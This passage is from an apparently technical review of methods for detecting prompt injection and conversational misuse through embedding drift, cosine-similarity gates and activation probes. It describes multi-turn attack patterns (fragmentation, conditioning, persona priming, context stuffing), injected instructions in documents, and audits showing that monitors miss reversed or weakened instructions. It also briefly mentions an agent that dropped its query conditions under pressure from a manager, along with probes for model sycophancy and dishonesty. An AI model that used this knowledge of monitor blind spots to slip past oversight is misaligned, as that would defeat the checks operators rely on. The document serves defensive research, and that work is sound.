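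"Zero-shot" usually means that a system has had no training examples of its task. Here the term applies only after the encoders have been fine-tuned on labelled attacks from the same five categories. The readout is a plain distance, but the fine-tuning adjusts the vectors to make that distance large for injections. Sekar and colleagues credit the fine-tuning with a significant improvement and give no results for the encoders without it, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how an off-the-shelf encoder would perform.

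We can check whether the injections changed the topic by comparing the five published sample pairs, one for each category. In each pair, the attacker wants the assistant to send an email containing the word "confirmation" to a particular address. In four of them, the clean version still contains that request. One clean version omits a passage telling the assistant that it holds an important administrative role but keeps the request that followed. The clean version of the fifth, a newsletter with a fake unsubscribe instruction, omits the request.

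Those four pairs are the reverse of matched pairs, because they keep the action and change its presentation, with additions such as fake system markup, claims of authority and scrambled characters. Five examples can't show how common this is among the 86,000. If they are typical, the detector has mostly learned to recognise unusual presentation and could miss the same request in a plain sentence.

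The method also needs a clean version of each email for comparison, but a new email arrives without one. An operator could ask a language model to write it, but the drift score would then depend on how well that model removes injections. If the model keeps a plainly worded malicious request, as GPT-3.5 did in four of the samples, the two texts may be nearly identical and the drift close to zero. The extra model call would also remove much of the speed that Sekar and colleagues present as the method's advantage.

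### Harmful prompts sent to the wrong chatbot

In 2024, Chua and colleagues published an off-topic guardrail that did well on harmful prompts, an early example of a result that depends on those prompts changing the topic. They trained and tested it on relevance, using pairs of system and user prompts written by GPT-4o, with cosine similarity as a baseline.

The cosine baseline was weak even at this task. On 17,201 test pairs, it had an AUROC of 0.89 but caught only 42% of off-topic prompts at its chosen threshold. A trained classifier that embeds the two prompts separately and classifies the resulting vectors caught 95%, and another that reads both prompts together caught 99%. The baseline and the classifiers use different encoders, so the use of cosine similarity may not explain the whole difference.

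Chua and colleagues then tested the trained classifiers on harmful prompts, each paired with a random system prompt. The classifier that embeds the two prompts separately caught 99% of HarmBench prompts, 97% of TrustLLM prompts and 86% of a set of locally specific harmful prompts. The other classifier caught between 74% and 83%.

The random pairing made these prompts off-topic, so the detection rates do not show that the classifiers recognise harm. The three collections also consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

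The rates also don't measure how the classifier handles harmful requests that fit the chatbot's job. For example, someone might ask the healthcare-policy chatbot how to claim for a treatment that never took place. The question is about healthcare policy, so its correct label under the training definition is "on-topic". A classifier that learns its task better will therefore let this question through more reliably.

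A fourth collection, JailbreakBench, also includes benign prompts, and the two classifiers had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.80 on it. This result is harder to interpret because the benign prompts may also have been given random system prompts. If so, they were off-topic too, and a detector of relevance alone should not have distinguished them from the harmful ones. Either Chua and colleagues paired the benign prompts differently, or the classifiers responded to something besides relevance.

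Singapore's Government Technology Agency, where two of the three authors work, has used the guardrail internally since September 2024, usually with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. It has applied the same method of generating training data to other problems, including leaks of the system prompt. Keeping a specialised chatbot on its subject is a reasonable use for such a classifier. Testing whether it detects misuse would require harmful and harmless prompts that are equally relevant to the chatbot.

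### Conversations with benign twins

Mishra and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2026 with a benchmark of 600 harmful conversations and 600 benign twins, each with eight user turns. It covers three kinds of attack, in which the user splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces (fragmentation), wears down the model's refusals with repeated pressure (conditioning), or collects harmless facts about a person until together they become sensitive (aggregation). A later version paraphrases the wording and adds two more kinds, in which the user asks for harmful content from a character that the model has been playing (persona priming) or hides the harmful request among long harmless ones (context stuffing).

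As a baseline, they scored each conversation by its highest drift from the opening turn. The AUROC over the original test set was 0.553, barely better than chance. To catch 90% of the harmful conversations, the detector had to flag 67% of the benign twins. The results for each kind of attack are much more extreme:

| Kind of attack | AUROC of drift alone, original wording | AUROC of drift alone, paraphrased |
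|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Conditioning | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Aggregation | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Persona priming | not included | 0.65 |
| Context stuffing | not included | 0.79 |

In the original aggregation set, every benign twin had a higher drift score than every harmful conversation, so drift separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction. This is likely because the twins were not as well matched as intended. The benign conversations are about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the harmful ones are about fictional private individuals. The near-perfect scores on fragmentation and conditioning may also come from content differences that the templates left in. An operator can't use these differences without knowing in advance which kind of attack is coming, because a high drift score indicates harm in one kind and harmlessness in another.

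Persona priming is the best test of on-topic misuse in the set because Mishra and colleagues designed its harmful conversations to stay on the topic the character has established. Drift detects them slightly better than chance, but an AUROC of 0.65 is too low for a useful alarm.

These conversations all come from templates. Mishra and colleagues also compared 750 human-written, gradually escalating attacks from CoSafe with ordinary chats of the same length. A score that combines drift with their two other signals had an AUROC of 0.083, so the harmless chats nearly always scored higher than the attacks. They attribute this to drift, which they say responds to "topical diversity rather than harmful content". People in ordinary chats do change subjects, and an attacker may stay on one, but the paper's own figures don't support drift as the main cause. On the same attacks and a larger set of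 chats, drift alone had an AUROC of 0.616, while the combined score had 0.063. The harmless chats may instead have scored high on another signal, the count of facts disclosed.

### Drift in layered designs

Since drift is weak evidence by itself, designers combine it with other signals or use it to decide when to look more closely. Mishra and colleagues tested a combined score that gives a weight of 0.35 to drift, 0.45 to the sensitive facts disclosed and 0.20 to the decline in refusals. On the original benchmark, removing drift from the score raised its AUROC from 0.598 to 0.672. A weighted sum like this must treat high drift as a sign of danger in every conversation, even though it was a sign of safety in the aggregation conversations.

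Mishra and colleagues improved on the maximum drift score by using a small neural network. Given only the sequence of drift scores from the paraphrased conversations, the network had an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.616 for the maximum. Their preferred network, which also receives the other signals, the length of each response, and similar features, reached 0.919. The gain depends on training on the same kind of attack. When they trained a version of the network on two of the three original kinds and tested it on the third, its AUROC was 1.00 on conditioning, 0.45 on fragmentation and 0.00 on aggregation.

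Language models that read the whole conversation did much better. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the transcript, ranked every harmful conversation above every benign one. Two small moderation models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, had AUROCs above 0.99 on the version with five kinds of attack. On human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, below the preferred network's 0.929. So the visible text contained enough information to identify the misuse in these tests, but the drift score did not capture it.

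In these measurements, computing the three drift signals took only slightly less time than running Llama Guard 3, although speed is the usual argument for using drift instead of a language-model check. The signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, and Llama Guard 3 processed a whole transcript of that length in 84 milliseconds. Qwen3Guard, the more reliable of the two moderation models, took about 1.2 seconds.

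Two groups also propose using drift to trigger escalation, but neither reports testing its scheme. Mishra and colleagues suggest that an alarm from the combined score should first lead to a warning and a request for clarification, then to extra confirmations, then to a stricter model, and finally to the end of the session. Chua and colleagues suggest running the fast embedding classifier on every prompt and sending only the uncertain cases to the slower classifier that reads both prompts together.

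In an escalation scheme, the language model checks only the requests that the drift score flags. If the drift score misses 40% of harmful requests, the whole system can catch at most 60%, even if the language model is perfect. This matters most for on-topic misuse, which tends to score low on drift and so skips the language model. Running the language model on a random sample of low-drift requests would at least let the operator estimate how much the drift score misses.

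Choosing a threshold is also difficult, a problem that appears in audits of similarity checks in working software too. Mishra and colleagues used CoSafe to set a threshold of 0.018 for their combined score, which flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample. The threshold they set on their own benchmark, 0.994, flagged none of 1,000. In an escalation scheme, the lower threshold would send every conversation to the expensive check, while the higher one might send almost none.

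Other proposals change the reference or the signal. For assistants that retrieve documents, Mishra and colleagues suggest measuring drift from the average embedding of the recently retrieved passages. This could reveal answers that depart from the documents, but not harmful use of the documents. For agents, they suggest recording which database fields and files the agent reads, and watching for access that grows steadily broader or more sensitive. They present both designs as hypotheses to test. The agent proposal is more promising for on-topic misuse because it measures what the agent does. In Voroshilov's mailing task, for instance, counting the contacts returned by each query could have revealed a jump far beyond the 14 eligible clients.

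## Audits of similarity thresholds and of the vectors behind them

Many similarity checks in agent software compare two texts directly, such as an instruction and its rewrite, and treat a cosine above some cutoff as a sign that both mean the same thing. In August 2026 Scott Frias tested that assumption in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, the audit that also surveyed such cutoffs. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful rewrite may change nearly every word. If cosine mostly follows wording, the reversal will look closer to the original than the faithful rewrite does.

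### Separating wording from meaning

To measure shared wording, Frias divides the number of distinct tokens that both texts contain by the number that either contains. This is the Jaccard overlap, which is 1 for identical vocabularies and 0 for disjoint ones. The audit then crosses two levels of overlap with two kinds of decision. Take the instruction "Keep the customer log after each run" as the anchor, the text with which every variant is compared:

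| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Keep the customer log after every run | Client records must stay in place once a job ends |
| Opposite decision | Delete the customer log after each run | Client records must be erased once a job ends |

Both variants with close wording have an overlap of 0.75 with the anchor, and both with distant wording have an overlap of 0. Comparing the two rows within a column therefore shows whether cosine similarity changes with the decision when wording is held fixed. Comparing the columns within a row shows whether it changes with wording.

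Frias built such sets for two tasks: judging whether two hypotheses are distinct, and judging whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task has ten anchors with four variants each, for 80 pairs in all. The audit tested nine encoder configurations, based on seven models, on these pairs.

All nine configurations almost perfectly separated pairs with close wording from pairs with distant wording, with AUROCs between 0.975 and 1.000. These values were high partly because the two levels of overlap were far apart. When Frias compared pairs with a smaller difference in overlap, the AUROCs fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

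With wording held fixed, AUROCs for the decision ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with medians of 0.74 and 0.73 on the two tasks. The configuration in the product Frias audited was close to chance, at 0.535 and 0.440. It shortens each embedding to 256 entries, but the full-length version was also close to chance, at 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening alone does not explain the failure.

### A guard that approved every edit

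That product uses the drift guard described earlier, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm when the cosine falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it flagged none. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and the cosine between the two was 0.9608.

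The lowest cosine among the 56 edits was 0.832, so none came near the alarm. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites in the test, whose cosines ran from 0.869 to 0.993. Since the two ranges overlap almost completely, a better threshold would not have rescued it. Even with a threshold tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad edits caught and the share of good ones passed, so a guard that approves everything scores 0.5.)

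The guard did worst on edits that changed a quantity or weakened an obligation, such as replacing "must" with "should". On one of the two sets of edits, the AUROC for weakened obligations was 0.000, meaning every such edit was closer to the original than every faithful rewrite was. That set had only five faithful rewrites, but the AUROC on the other set was still only 0.125. The AUROCs for negation edits were closer to chance, at 0.433 and 0.442.

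Deleting a constraint was nearer still, at 0.480 and 0.467. The agent in Voroshilov's mailing task broke its instructions this way when it left a condition out of its queries. A database query differs from an English instruction, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a similarity monitor would have noticed the missing condition.

Frias also tested components from two popular toolkits for building agents, at their default settings. A LlamaIndex grader accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers. A LangChain filter removes documents as redundant if their cosine similarity is above 0.95. It dropped the document that disagreed with the anchor between 20% and 90% of the time. None of the four component test suites that Frias read included a pair of texts with shared wording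 but different decisions, so the developers' tests could not have revealed the problem.

The audit then applied five thresholds from real software and vendor guidance to all nine encoder configurations and both tasks, for a total of 90 combinations. The best balanced accuracy was 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

These results come from a single author and a small set of texts. Each cell of the design has only ten pairs, so most of the confidence intervals for individual cells include chance. One language model generated the pairs, mostly as short instructions about software or clinical work, and one annotator labelled them. The failure on 56 edits is solid evidence about this guard, whose threshold lay far below every cosine in the test. But Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end, so the result doesn't show how often similarity gates fail elsewhere.

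### Test sets that make encoders look worse than they are

A developer who writes test cases by hand tends to reverse a decision by changing a word or two and restate it by rewriting the whole sentence. In the audit's texts, natural reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the anchor, and full restatements had about 0.06. A test built this way compares opposite decisions in similar wording with matching decisions in different wording. It leaves out opposite decisions in different wording and matching decisions in similar wording.

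Frias simulated this by using only those two cells. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the others. A developer would conclude from these numbers that the encoders represent meaning backwards. On the full design, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815.

Distances were misleading in the same way. In the unmatched comparison, a reversal moved the embedding less than a restatement did in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. With wording matched, the reversal moved it further in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias had treated the first result as a headline finding until language-model agents reviewed it and traced it to the difference in overlap in wording.

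The unmatched test is misleading about what the encoders can represent, but it is a reasonable guide to how a gate will perform, since real reversals are often small edits and real agreements are often restatements. A gate that compares raw cosines will confuse the two even if the embeddings encode the change of decision, because the change of wording affects the cosine more.

### Repairs that failed on separately written text

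Frias wrote down predictions and pass marks before trying two repairs. The first replaced the encoder with mxbai, one of the best in the audit. The second was a small classifier that used both the cosine and the Jaccard overlap, so it could in principle discount similarity due to shared words. Frias fitted both on the 80 pairs and tested them on the two sets of edits used for the drift guard. The table also includes an earlier result for a natural-language-inference model, which takes two texts together and predicts whether one follows from the other.

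| Repair | First set of edits | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine plus word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Inference model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Chance is 0.5 throughout. The classifier with word overlap had to reach 0.70 on the second set, and Frias had predicted that it would.

The gate failed because overlap related to faithfulness differently in the two sets. In the first set, faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, while the harmful edits averaged about 0.65, so high overlap was a warning sign. In the second set, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, which made overlap a poor guide. A team that tested only on its own examples would have measured 0.750 and released a gate that did little better than chance on other people's text.

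"Other people" slightly overstates what Frias tested. The second set came from a separate writing session with no access to the first set or the code, but not from an independent author. Text from an independent author would probably differ even more, so the failure is worrying despite the weak separation between the two sets.

### Whether the vectors or the readout are at fault

Near-chance performance by cosine doesn't prove that an embedding lacks information about the decision, since two texts can have equal drift scores but different vectors, as in the two-axis example. With some encoders, even plain cosine can distinguish the texts. Frias compared reversals with paraphrases at a matched overlap of about 0.72. The two strongest configurations, BGE and mxbai, separated them with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.895 on the hypothesis task, and 0.79 and 0.82 on the constraint task. Each figure comes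 from very few pairs, and the confidence interval for the highest is 0.73 to 1.00.

These encoders still don't work well as a gate with a single threshold. The best cosine cutoff for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for differently worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26 across all configurations and tasks. An ordinary gate doesn't measure word overlap, so it must use one cutoff for both, which lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15.

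Work on negation also points to a real but small signal. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) diagnoses "negation blindness" in general-purpose text embeddings, though the name may overstate the problem. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how adding "not" to a concept changes its text embedding in a vision-language model. The vector moved by 31% of its length. The direction was fairly consistent, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the movements for different concepts. If both vectors have length 1, a movement of 0.31 leaves a cosine of about 0.95 between "X" and "not X". A linear classifier could use such a consistent shift, but a similarity threshold of 0.60 or 0.80 would not detect it.

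*The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested audio-language encoders and found that adding or removing a negation produced only 30% as much drift as replacing one sound with another, averaged over five versions of one encoder, and 12% as much for a second encoder. Both results concern short descriptions of pictures or sounds, so they support the general pattern but don't measure misuse.

Changing the distance measure does not help by itself. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

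‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v)),

so straight-line distance ranks pairs exactly as cosine does. Frias found a pipeline that projected finished embeddings into a curved, hyperbolic space before measuring distance. Every vector of length 1 lands at the same distance from the centre of that space, and the new distance turns out to be a rising function of the old one. The ranking of pairs, and therefore the AUROC, cannot change.

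What can change the ranking is the vector with which the monitor compares each text. Let μ₊ be the average vector of harmful examples and μ₋ the average of harmless ones. One common readout takes the difference between two cosines:

s(x) = cos(x, μ₊) − cos(x, μ₋) = (x / ‖x‖) · (μ₊ / ‖μ₊‖ − μ₋ / ‖μ₋‖)

The right-hand side is a dot product with a fixed direction, so this readout is linear once each vector is scaled to length 1. Unlike a drift score, it uses harmful examples as well as harmless ones. A fitted classifier, such as logistic regression, can also reduce the weight of directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

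The weights in a readout can greatly affect how well it separates two classes. Suppose the class averages differ by 2 units along an axis that mostly reflects subject matter, and by 1 unit along an axis that reflects the action. Within each class, texts vary independently along the two axes, following bell curves with standard deviations of 10 and 1 respectively. A readout along the difference of the averages, (2, 1), gives most weight to the noisy axis and has an AUROC of 0.57. Dividing each difference by the variance along its axis gives the weights (0.02, 1) and an AUROC of 0.76 with the same vectors and labelled examples.

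### Several readouts on the same activations

In Sun and colleagues' study of chat models playing characters, linear probes clearly beat nearest neighbours by cosine. They had each model hold four conversations on each of five topics for every character, and never split a conversation between training and test data. Replacing cosine with straight-line distance changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. The usual corrections to cosine, centring the activations or removing the directions in which they varied most, made almost no difference either.

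The probe's advantage depended on having enough data. Sun and colleagues measured how much cosine neighbours improved when restricted to directions taken from the probe, on the simpler task of identifying which of five emotions a character had. In one model, the restriction raised AUROC by 0.130 with about 9,000 activations but by only 0.046 with about 1,000. When they used only the first turn of each conversation to identify the characters, the improvement disappeared in two of the three models.

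How a probe pools tokens can matter more than whether it is fitted. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to compare logistic regression with a difference-of-means probe, which scores a vector by its dot product with μ₊ − μ₋. They trained the probes to detect high-stakes conversations using synthetic prompts, then tested them on 2,984 real conversations. Logistic regression averaged over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.774, an attention probe had 0.755, and difference of means over all tokens had 0.737. Logistic regression and difference of means both fell to about 0.69 when they used only the last token.

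The order was different for sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's false claim. The best probe on arithmetic questions was difference of means at the last token, at 0.879, and the two probes that averaged over all tokens came last. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer by how well a difference-of-means probe did on it, which may have favoured that method. They explain that averaging dilutes the difference between sycophantic and honest replies, which share a template and differ mainly in the final word. Differences in pooling can therefore account for part of a gap between two monitors even when both read the same model.

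In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested the difference-of-cosines readout alongside linear probes, attention probes and probes on sparse-autoencoder features. One task was to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with up to 1,750 harmless emails and as few as one example of spam. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with up to 340 honest answers. They repeated each experiment with ten random splits of the data.

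With one to ten positive examples, training on all available negatives rather than equal numbers of each class raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. These averages combine different readouts, so they can't be used to compare cosine with the fitted probes.

The readouts reacted differently to synthetic data. Tyagi and Heimersheim asked a language model to write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of examples raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.026. With ten or twenty times as many, the cosine readout got much worse, linear probes stopped improving, and the sparse-autoencoder probes continued to improve. The cosine readout doesn't fit weights, but it still depends on which examples go into its class averages. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that repetitive synthetic emails pulled the class average away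 from real spam.

### The same classifiers on activations and embeddings

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained the same classifiers on activations and on text vectors, using the same examples, for 15 open chat models. They trained each detector on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and took activations at the last token of the user's request. The text vectors came from either an off-the-shelf sentence encoder or TF-IDF, which represents a text by weighted counts of its words and word pairs.

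The test consisted of 2,248 prompts, each reworded to superficially suggest the wrong label. Some harmful requests came with a persuasive justification, and some harmless instructions contained violent-sounding words. The last column of the table gives the share of harmful prompts that each detector caught when it flagged as many harmless prompts as the chat model refused, typically 4.5%. The chat model refused 32% of the harmful prompts.

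| Vectors | Readout | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Difference of cosines to class averages | 0.65 | 24% |
| Activations | Linear classifier | 0.81 | 32% |
| Activations | Small neural network | 0.81 | 36% |
| Sentence embeddings | Linear classifier | 0.79 | 33% |
| Sentence embeddings | Small neural network | 0.81 | 35% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | Linear classifier | 0.75 | 24% |

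On activations, replacing cosine similarity with a linear classifier raised the AUROC by about 0.16. Replacing embeddings with activations, with a linear classifier on both, raised it by only 0.015. That difference was clear in only four of the 15 models, and embeddings did better in one of those four. Cosine similarity on activations did worse than a classifier on word counts. With 500 examples per class, the best activation detector reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the linear classifier on embeddings.

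Fitting explains only part of the 0.16 gain. The cosine readout, called Latent Guard, averages its score over every layer, while the linear classifier uses the single layer that did best in cross-validation. A version of Latent Guard that standardised the activations and ignored the earliest layers narrowed the gap, reaching 0.70.

Activations had an advantage on some prompts. On harmful requests with a persuasive justification, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, and clearly higher for all 15 models. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar also set the threshold using only the harmless instructions with alarming words. The share of harmful prompts caught was then 47 to 57 percentage points higher for trained activation detectors than for the model's refusals, but only about 3 points higher for the neural network on embeddings. The training data included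 many harmless requests with alarming words, so the advantage might shrink on other kinds of alarming wording. But the embedding classifier had the same training data and did not learn to distinguish these requests from harmful ones.

### Training a direction in embedding space

In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) worked with oncologists to build probes on text embeddings, rather than activations, that grade the questions patients type into a Czech cancer centre's website. Each question gets separate grades from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. A cough gets 0 for medical urgency, and a swollen face with trouble breathing gets 2.

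They wanted a direction that represented urgency without also representing the subject of the question. Where they could, they therefore paired each high-grade question with a low-grade one on the same topic, subtracted the second embedding from the first, and averaged the differences. Whatever the two questions have in common tends to cancel. They scaled the resulting direction ŵ to length 1, as they had the embeddings, so a question's score is

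ŵ · e(x) = cos(ŵ, e(x)).

The score is still a cosine. Unlike a drift score, it uses a reference learned from examples of what the operator wants to detect.

Řeháček and colleagues tested the probe on 90 real questions that two oncologists had graded. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The probe reached 0.65 on medical urgency and 0.81 on psychological urgency. A 20-billion-parameter safety model that read the questions reached 0.64 and 0.76, and the oncologists agreed with each other at 0.78 and 0.96. The probe's figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used these same questions to choose the best of several encoders and settings.

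Part of the success came from the vectors. Most of the encoders accept an instruction along with the text, and the best result on medical urgency came from an instruction that described it. Agreement on that scale was 0.60 to 0.65 with a task-specific instruction and 0.21 to 0.51 without one. An operator with such an encoder can therefore change what the embedding emphasises before training any readout.

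The third scale, topic sensitivity, lacked matched pairs because it depends on the subject itself. Řeháček and colleagues had no low-grade questions on the same topics to subtract, so in 82% of cases they subtracted the average of all low-grade questions, which were administrative. Agreement was only 0.49. The topic of a question explained 81% of the variation in its sensitivity score, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for psychological urgency. The direction mostly separated clinical subjects from administrative ones.

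The researchers tested the two urgency probes by changing a question's urgency grade while keeping its topic. This moved the score 3.7 times as far as a paraphrase did for medical urgency and 6.2 times as far for psychological urgency. The ratio for topic sensitivity was lower, at 1.9. With matched training pairs, a single direction in ordinary embeddings can therefore respond more to what a text reports than to its wording.

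The medical probe caught all 28 real emergencies, while the safety model missed eight. But the probe also escalated 19.5% of 133 harmless questions, and the safety model escalated none. A hospital could accept that many false alarms more easily than the operator of a busy chatbot could. GPT-5.4, not a doctor, labelled these emergencies, although the probe also caught all nine that oncologists had labelled.

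Probes trained on activations have similar trouble with new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly beat a word-based baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set. On that set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another. Frias's classifier, fitted to cosine similarity and word overlap, failed in much the same way on text from a different session.

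When an activation probe beats an embedding drift score, usually only the probe was trained on harmful examples. Part of its apparent advantage may therefore come from that training, and an operator can also train a classifier on embeddings. On the reworded prompts, a classifier trained this way did almost as well as one using activations, without access to the chat model. Activations did better on persuasive and alarming wording, which is a reason to keep testing them against a classifier trained on embeddings of the same examples.

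## Detectors built on internal activations

Most activation detectors use a simple readout, such as a linear classifier or a distance from an average. They differ more in which activations they read, when they read them, and what examples they need. These choices largely determine which kinds of on-topic misuse a detector could catch.

### Activations before and after a document

A prompt injection succeeds when a model treats an instruction in a document as if it came from the user. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, try to detect this by recording the model's activations twice. Let a(u) be the activation at the last token when the model has read only the user's request u, and let a(u, d) be the activation when it has also read a document d. The activation delta is

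Δ = a(u, d) − a(u).

A logistic regression then predicts from Δ whether the document contains an instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues call the change it detects "task drift", which is largely unrelated to the drift score of an embedding monitor. A document on an unexpected subject causes no task drift unless it also tells the model to do something, and any instruction in the document counts, even a harmless one.

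The classifier's training data consisted of Wikipedia paragraphs, some with an inserted instruction such as a trivia question or an everyday writing task. The test documents contained malicious requests, coding tasks and jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training), none of which appeared in the training data. At the best layer, the classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on each of six models.

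A coding task inserted into a Wikipedia paragraph also changes the subject, so Abdelnabi and colleagues ran further tests on one model, Phi-3 3.8B, with the subject held fixed. In one test, the user's question and the injected question were about the same paragraph, and they reported an AUROC of 0.999. That test's results table is identical to the table for a different experiment, so one of them may be a copying error.

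In a stricter test, the harmless documents also contained the same questions, but as ordinary prose, such as "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France? The answer is Paris". The classifier had an AUROC of 0.997 at layer 23, compared with 0.618 at layer 0 and 0.577 at layer 7. The later layers therefore distinguish a question addressed to the model from one mentioned in passing, even when the subject is the same. However, the injected questions all followed the phrase "Now also please answer the following", so a search for that phrase might have worked just as well.

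On the main test set, the probe on Phi-3 14B slightly outperformed two text classifiers, with an AUROC of 0.996 compared with 0.988 for Microsoft's Prompt Shields and 0.974 for Meta's Prompt Guard. On a private set of about 13,000 documents, which included other languages, very long texts and subtler phrasing, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.934, below the 0.959 of a proprietary classifier trained on similar data. After retraining on that data, the probe reached 0.989.

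The score also depends on what the user has told the model to do with a document. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 chat conversations, which naturally contain many instructions. For this experiment they used a learned distance between the two sets of activations, which averaged 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for injected ones. The conversations averaged 1.15 when the prompt only described them as conversations, and 0.54 when it firmly told the model to ignore any instructions inside them. A classifier that reads only the document would give the same score in both cases. One that also reads the prompt could in principle make the same adjustment.

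Activation deltas work well for some on-topic injections. In Gong and colleagues' workshop example, an instruction to change the start time to 11 a.m. barely alters the announcement, but the planning notes still contain an instruction. If the attacker changed the time in the notes instead, there would be no instruction to detect. The method also doesn't cover misuse by the user, or cases like Voroshilov's mailing agent, which dropped its conditions under pressure from its manager.

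Abdelnabi and colleagues later included the method among the defences in LLMail-Inject, a public competition. Sekar and colleagues used emails written by the competition's participants to test embedding drift.

### A direction for harmful intent

An activation delta indicates where an instruction came from, but not whether it is harmful. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The simplest version is the difference of means described earlier, fitted to 100 harmful prompts (average activation μ₊) and 100 harmless ones (average μ₋) and scaled to length 1:

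w = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

A new prompt's score is its projection onto this direction, w · a(x). Llorente-Saguer computed the single vector a(x) by taking the largest value of each entry across all the prompt's tokens. A second version starts from the same direction and adjusts it to rank more of the training pairs correctly.

The study covers 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from four families. Each family includes a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version altered to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. For comparison, Llorente-Saguer also measured the angle between each prompt's activation and the average harmless activation. The angle increases as its cosine falls, so it ranks prompts exactly as a drift score on activations would.

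| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction between class averages | Activations | 0.975 | 71% |
| Adjusted direction | Activations | 0.982 | 80% |
| Angle from the harmless average | Activations | below 0.78 | below 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.994 | 93% |
| WildGuard | Text | 0.998 | over 99% |
| ShieldGemma | Text | 0.939 | 30% |

The angle did poorly even though Llorente-Saguer reversed its scores whenever the harmful prompts were closer to the harmless average. Like the drift score on embeddings, the angle measures how unusual a prompt is, and using activations instead of embeddings doesn't by itself fix that weakness.

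ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 but missed 70% of the harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. It did worst when the harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that look dangerous, where it caught only 15% to 31% of the harmful prompts, depending on their source.

Two of the text classifiers clearly beat the probes. They are much larger than the models Llorente-Saguer probed, and they took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt, whereas a probe adds about 4 milliseconds to the model's normal processing. These results support using a probe as a fast first check, but they don't show that the activations contain information that a good text classifier would miss.

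The study did not hold the topic fixed. Its harmful training prompts came from AdvBench and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so a classifier that checked only for final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer noticed the difference before training anything and removed the punctuation, but the collections still differ in subject matter. The adjusted direction had an average AUROC of at least 0.975 against XSTest for each source of harmful prompts, so it isn't just reacting to alarming words. But XSTest does not match each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic.

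### One label, several directions

A different way of reading the same layer gives a different direction, so w is not the model's only harm direction. For the four instruction-following models, Llorente-Saguer compared the direction found from the largest values across the tokens with the direction found at the last token, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. The angle between the two averaged about 73°, where 90° would mean they had nothing in common.

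Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction w from every activation,

a′ = a − (a · w) w,

and fitted a new direction to what was left. When the detector read the last token, its AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40. When it read the largest values across the tokens, the AUROC changed by at most 0.02. The second detector hardly depended on the direction that was crucial to the first. This is good evidence against treating a successful probe as the discovery of the feature the model itself uses.

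On these four models, at a 1% false-alarm rate, detectors that read the last token of a formatted prompt caught 91% of harmful prompts, while detectors that used the largest values across an unformatted prompt caught 81%.

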